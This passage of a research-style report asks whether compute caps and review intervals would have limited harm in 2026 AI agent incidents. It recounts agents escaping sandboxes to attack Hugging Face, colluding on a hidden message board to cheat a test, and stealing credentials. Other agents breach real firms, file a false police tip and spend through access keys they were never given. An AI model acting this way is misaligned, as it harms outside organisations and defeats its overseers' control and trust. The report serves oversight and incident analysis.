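*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) also finds diminishing returns from long runs. On open-ended tasks, agents made strong early gains, but a long run eventually did worse than independent fresh attempts. A cap that forces an agent to start again may therefore improve its results.

Luck helps too. Astra solved one of Epoch's conjectures in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271. A cap of $100 would have stopped four of those attempts and let two finish. If each new run under that cap has a one-in-three chance, three runs succeed about 70% of the time and ten runs about 98%. (Six attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and Astra might work differently if it knew it had only $100.)

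A determined user might be able to split even the 20-hour attack into shorter runs, although each step builds on the one before. AISI's long runs already depended on summaries that replaced older parts of the conversation, and the user could give a similar summary to the next run. Credentials stolen in the first run would probably still work in the second.

The company can close this gap for its own agents by capping the total across runs as well as each run. This is harder for an AI provider, because a customer can open several accounts or switch to another provider. No provider's cap applies to a model that people download and run on their own machines, and those models aren't far behind the ones providers host. AISI found that one of them, GLM-5.2, got as far through the simulated attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier. Caps are therefore much better suited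 to limiting a company's own agents than to stopping someone who wants to do harm.

### How much useful work a cap prevents

Budgets that make long attacks harder also make long legitimate tasks harder. This matters less if the agent's normal tasks need fewer tokens than the harmful ones its operator fears.

It seems possible to reduce token budgets somewhat for ordinary software work without hurting performance much. On SWE-Bench Pro, capping runs at 16 million tokens instead of 30 million would have lowered the models' scores by only 0.3 points, and 16 million is well below what any tested model needed to finish the simulated attack. A smaller budget would also make little difference to many failed runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench, 92% to 100% of the unsolved attempts ended because the model kept repeating much the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens.

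AISI's work with the security company Irregular suggests a way to find a sensible cap, which is to compare the cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes) at different budgets. With a very small budget, the cost per success is high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. A cap near the lowest point saves money but still prevents some late successes. Among the hacking exercises, those would include the 8% that needed at least 10 million tokens.

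A budget large enough for the most ambitious work is also large enough for a long attack. AISI cites a test by Epoch in which a model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild existing software, a job that would have taken an engineer weeks. That is more than 30 times the minimum needed for the simulated attack. A company that wants such work from its agents therefore has to restrict what they can access or check on them along the way.

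### Agents that find more resources

A tight budget could backfire if it gives an agent a reason to obtain resources it wasn't given. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user of OpenAI's forum describes a case from July 2026. The user had split a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions on a subscription plan and told each one to keep working until its share was complete. One session used an access key from an application's settings to run the work through OpenAI's paid service, which the subscription didn't cover. It made 1,917 requests in a day and used 62 million tokens, which cost about $453.

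The user had neither permitted nor forbidden this. The agent's own log didn't include the requests because they came from separate programs the agent had written. The user found out from the billing page, which showed a bill of $812 despite a $600 monthly limit.

The user says the agent did this because it had hit its usage limit. The billing records support the claim that it spent the money, but the evidence for this cause is weaker. Based on the line numbers quoted in the post, the new programs appear at the start of the saved log and the limit message at the end, so the agent may have turned to the paid service before it hit the limit, simply because the service was a good way to finish the job.

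The software company Improvado reports a similar case, in which its own agents met an obstacle, found a working access key and spent $1,768 in one night, despite instructions not to use that key. Improvado doesn't identify the obstacle as a budget limit, so this case shows only that a blocked agent may use whatever it can reach. OpenAI's long-running model behaved similarly when its sandbox blocked a submission.

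Some evidence also suggests that agents take little notice of their budgets. Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes tests by the research group of a company that sells software for managing business spending. Coding agents could see how many of their 50,000 tokens remained, but they never mentioned the count in over 14,000 messages and never used a tool for requesting more in over 5,000 turns. When the researchers made a GPT-5.4 agent decide at the limit whether to extend its own budget, it approved the extension 79% of the time with neutral wording and 97% when approval was the default.

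These tests suggest that a small budget doesn't by itself make an agent seek money. But the researchers didn't test whether an agent would use a paid account it could access, and the tasks were fairly small. Newer models may also track their remaining budget more closely. Adamczewski and Bloom write that Astra paced its work according to the budget its tools showed, although they didn't test this separately. No experiment found so far randomly assigns agents tight or loose budgets and counts how often they try to get more.

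Until someone runs that experiment, operators can at least keep payment details and access keys where the agent can't read them. They also shouldn't let the agent decide whether its budget grows. Letting a second AI model decide isn't reliable either. Ramp Labs had six models judge, from a summary of the work so far, whether an agent would succeed with more tokens. The models were right 49% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the summary came with wrong advice from a supposed colleague, one model's accuracy fell to 6%.

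## What the incidents of 2026 show about time and scale

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The test involved tens of thousands of agents, many of them ran for days, and OpenAI didn't learn that they were responsible until a week after the break-in ended. The incident is therefore the best real case for examining whether shorter supervision intervals or smaller compute budgets reduce harm. The year's other known incidents were smaller, and some were over so quickly that neither limit would have mattered. Any conclusion is a judgement, since nobody can rerun an incident with different limits.

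### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack software through a given security flaw. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the most its models could do. Agents got different token budgets, some far larger than OpenAI's products offer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that many agents ran for several days, but OpenAI had the exact figures redacted. OpenAI does not describe a maximum run time, a concurrency cap or scheduled human checks. Security software monitored the network, while the monitors that read models' reasoning mainly covered OpenAI's internal coding agents.

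The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. Some reached the internet just after midnight UTC on Wednesday 8 July, and that day agents began leaving each other messages in a shared storage service. About 1,200 of them eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat on the test. On Friday an agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed online and passed them on. Agents took the first internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, and about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

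Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour. By the time the company shut them out on Monday, they had run commands on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, taken credentials and gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure.

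Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI tools with much of the detection. OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It recognised its own part in the attack on 20 July, after a separate alarm. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so.

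Hugging Face detected the attack and cut the agents off within two and a half days of the first leak of internal data. OpenAI, the only party that could stop the agents themselves, took nine days to learn of the attack.

### When somebody would have had to look

The first leak came at 9:38 on Friday night and the last action that Hugging Face recovered came at 7:14 on Monday morning, in the time zone of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. A reviewer who checked the test every working day would have missed the whole attack. But the stolen logins had been on the message board since early Friday morning, so a review that afternoon could have found them.

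The reviewer might not have stopped the test, because OpenAI's staff had already seen similar behaviour and let it continue. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the storage service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

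Eight days later, heavy agent activity had crashed the service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. This time OpenAI took the service offline and repaired it. But the incident response leaders didn't grasp the significance of the message board, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The 27 June alert is the more troubling failure for anyone who relies on check-ins, because people looked, understood roughly what was happening and let the agents carry on.

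They did act when the evidence was more serious, on 5 July and again on 19 July. By Saturday 11 July, the message board contained live credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, which was at least as alarming as what they found on 5 July. A daily check that included weekends would therefore probably have cut the attack short, though it is much less certain that the check would have prevented it.

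Reading every transcript was not feasible. METR's investigators spent about $400,000 on AI analysis over six days, mostly to study some 1,300 transcripts. That is about $300 per transcript, although their analysis went much deeper than a check-in would.

Reviewing a random sample of transcripts would have taken less effort. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. If there were 20,000 agents in total, a reviewer who opened 50 transcripts at random would have had a 12% chance of including at least one of those 53. By the time the attack began, at least 533 agents had been on the board for four hours or more, which would have raised the chance to about 74%.

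Checking the storage service itself would have taken even less work. METR examined a copy, made on 20 July, of the section that the agents used as their main board. It estimated that, apart from the messages, less than 5% of the entries looked like ordinary use. One person looking at the list of entries could have seen that something was wrong without opening a transcript. For large groups of agents, it therefore makes sense to schedule checks of shared systems as well as individual runs.

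### Agents that passed on their work

Individual budgets did little to contain the group. About ten hours after the main message board started, its founder met a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent the newcomer its notes, and the newcomer later directed large parts of the group's work. Other agents that had nearly used up their budgets volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest.

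A smaller budget for each agent might have prevented the most ambitious coordination, or it might just have led to more frequent handovers. A budget for the whole test would have been harder to get around, but without the redacted figures, outsiders can't work out how low it would have needed to be.

METR attributes part of the outcome to scale. It says the agents could organise such ambitious projects because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands at once and some had budgets for many days of work. It also believes the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. This is good evidence for a concurrency cap, which would probably have made the attack smaller. A cap might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI traces the main chain of intrusions to a single agent, although that agent used what others had found and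 shared.

The effect of a shorter time limit is harder to judge. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make it look legitimate to the scoring system, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. A four-hour limit on each agent would have come too late to prevent the cheat, but it would have stopped each agent from continuing with the later work, although new agents could have taken over.

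OpenAI also has the closest data in this area to a direct comparison of budgets. It ran agents at several levels of reasoning effort and found that the longer a model could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. This points in favour of tighter budgets, but OpenAI doesn't state whether it assigned tasks to the effort levels at random. The comparison is also per run, so it can't show whether the risk rises as a run goes on. The agents also influenced one another, since one with a small budget could find the board only because another agent had already set it up.

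The budgets mattered most on tasks that were probably impossible. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI had cut those attempts short, it would have lost little information about its models' abilities. But it would have had to identify the impossible tasks from earlier failures, and a task that no model has solved may just be very hard.

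At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, which came close to being an accidental test of a hard stop. METR suspects that an outside process killed them, but doesn't know why. By early that day, all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had gone, and activity then fell sharply. METR also attributes the fall to the attack's failure to find anything useful about the scoring. The agents still running remained dangerous, and almost 24 hours later they downloaded Hugging Face's source code.

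New agents could also continue the work of earlier ones. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the storage service and used them to regain administrator access. Replacing an agent therefore erases its progress only if someone also deletes what it left behind.

### From alarm to stop

The events of 19 July also show how much agents can do between an alarm and the response. OpenAI's security software flagged unusual activity in the storage service at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's own systems and took control of a machine outside their sandbox.

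OpenAI's timeline puts the theft of the secrets at 14:43. The agents would probably not have stolen them if staff had halted the runs within half an hour of the alarm, as the rule OpenAI adopted in August would require for a critical alert. But the first alarm concerned account activity, and responders linked it to the test only later. Even under the new rule, someone would have had to classify the alarm as critical and know which runs to stop.

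OpenAI claims that if its current monitors had been running in July, they would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But a page only alerts a person, who must still decide whether to intervene, and the person on call in June had decided to let the run continue.

### Anthropic's breaches

The Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In four runs, models attacked the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.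 In another, the model published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth, the model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application.

The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had found all three cases by the next day. Almost all of the roughly three-month delay therefore passed before anyone looked. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

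An earlier case came to light after these three. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, an early version of another model broke into an outside system in January. Anthropic's first review left out a batch of transcripts and so missed the breach, which went unnoticed for at least six months.

A weekly review of the logs would have come too late to stop any single run, but it could well have prevented the later ones. Anthropic halted its tests as soon as it saw what had happened, so it would presumably have halted them in the spring if it had seen the problem then. If the January breach had the same cause, catching it promptly might have prevented all the others. Preventing later incidents in this way doesn't require checks every few minutes.

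Check-ins during the runs might also have helped in some cases. To publish the package, the model had to set up an email account, and it tried several ways to get a phone number and the money to pay for one. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realized from this effort that the exercise had become real. In the four runs against one company, the model wrote in its reasoning that the target was real but continued anyway. A reviewer who saw either the attempts to set up the account or this reasoning would have had good reason to stop the run.

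However, a reviewer would have had to open the transcript of a bad run, and only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. At ten minutes per run, one person working full time would have needed about twelve years to review them all. Anthropic concludes that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

It is unclear whether a lower compute budget would have helped. The models used fairly basic methods, which suggests that the break-ins needed little compute. A cap on the number of outside systems an agent may contact would have been a more relevant limit for the run that scanned 9,000 of them.

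### A false tip to the police

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account of a real unsolved killing. An automated test required it to make up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October, explains that the instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

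Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), so detection took 72 days. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) also dates the discovery to late September. The police, who heard from Anthropic only in the week of the disclosure, called the two-month delay unacceptable. The tip did no known harm because a filter had marked it as spam and no investigator received it.

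Neither limit would probably have prevented this. The harmful act was a single form submission, which takes seconds and uses almost no compute. Running fewer tests would have made a model less likely to come across such a page, but it would also have cut useful tests by the same proportion. Requiring approval before any form submission would have stopped it. A daily log review would have let Anthropic withdraw the tip the next day, which would have mattered a great deal if a detective had been working on it.

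The same disclosure covered other cases, many involving government websites. In two cases, models obtained public data without paying the fee that agencies normally charge. Afterwards, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### A health portal, a set of test runs and two bills

In June, an OpenAI agent got into a portal for Australian Medicare data. Geo News describes this as the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website, and reports that OpenAI apologised in September. OpenAI therefore learned of the breach within four months. A short interval between check-ins might have prevented the breach if the agent spent hours trying to get in, but no practical interval would have if it took two minutes.

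In AISI's tests with live internet access, ten of 122 runs produced a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Even if someone had stopped each of those ten runs right after its first unsanctioned action, ten actions would still have happened. Perfect detection without prevention could therefore have avoided at most nine of the 19.

Accidents with ordinary coding agents tend to be either very fast, or slow and expensive. No check-in could have come soon enough to stop OpenAI's long-running model from issuing its command to kill every process it could. Overspending usually happens more slowly. An hourly check-in would probably have paused Improvado's agents, which spent $1,768 overnight, until staff arrived in the morning. It might not have helped the Codex user whose agent ran up $453 on a paid service, because the spending didn't appear in the agent's log. A cap on the paid account would have limited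 the loss in both cases if the provider had enforced it.

### The incidents compared

The last two columns of the table give the most reasonable answer to whether each limit would have reduced the harm, even without preventing the incident. "Lower cap" covers budgets and limits on the number of agents.

| Incident | Agents and length | Noticed after | Shorter interval | Lower cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
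| Hugging Face break-in | About 700 agents, 2.4 days | 9 days (OpenAI) | Likely | Likely |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Six separate runs | Roughly 3 months (earliest case) | Likely | Unknown |
| Anthropic's January breach | One model | At least 6 months | Unknown | Unknown |
| False police tip | One agent, one submission | 72 days | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Australian health portal | One agent | At most 4 months | Unknown | Unknown |
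| AISI's live-internet runs | 10 of 122 runs | – | Unknown | Unknown |
| Improvado's bill | One night | – | Likely | Likely |
| Codex user's bill | One session, one day | – | Unknown | Likely |

Shorter supervision intervals would likely have helped in two of the larger incidents, for different reasons. At Hugging Face, a check-in would have interrupted an attack in progress, while at Anthropic it would mostly have revealed a faulty set-up before the next run used it. In the incidents where a lower compute cap would likely have helped, the harm grew with the number of agents or the money they spent.

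In the incidents with known dates, the companies running the agents took between nine days and more than six months to notice, while supervision intervals are usually minutes or hours. Going from no regular review to a weekly one would have made far more difference than going from hourly check-ins to one every ten minutes.

### What disclosed cases leave out

These incidents are a selected sample. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed a break-in, and its first search missed a case. Other companies may have found nothing because they haven't looked. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Casar (2026) complained that the company hadn't answered his question about how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether the known cases are typical.

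The table also can't show how often the two limits already work. If an agent runs out of budget before it gets out of its sandbox, or a reviewer stops it at a check-in, there is usually no incident to disclose.

Rates depend heavily on what investigators count. The share of AISI's test runs with an unsanctioned action was nearly 2,000 times the share of Anthropic's runs in which an agent broke into a real organisation. AISI counted a much broader class of behaviour and gave its agents internet access by design, so neither figure is a good estimate of the risk in ordinary use.

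In hindsight, almost any control looks useful. A daily check would probably have shortened the Hugging Face attack, but so would several other measures. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that running agents with the instructions and harness from its Codex product could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of its previous level. Dropping the impossible tasks would have removed much of the motive to cheat. Anthropic's breaches would probably not have happened if someone had checked the internet connection beforehand. The incidents can show that a limit might have helped, but not that it would have been the best use of the same effort. They also don't show how much of a burden it would have been on the thousands of runs in which nothing went wrong.

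The reviewer in these hypothetical cases also knows what to look for, whereas the staff on call on 27 June did not. Counting a check-in as a success assumes that the reviewer opens the right transcript, recognises the danger and has the authority to stop the run.

Better disclosures would reduce some of this uncertainty. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to establish the conditions of an incident and which safeguards were active. METR's own work on the Hugging Face attack had a narrower scope and did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. If companies also published each agent's budget, its running time and when a person first looked at its work, outsiders could at least check whether the agents that caused harm ran longer or used more compute than the others in the same test.
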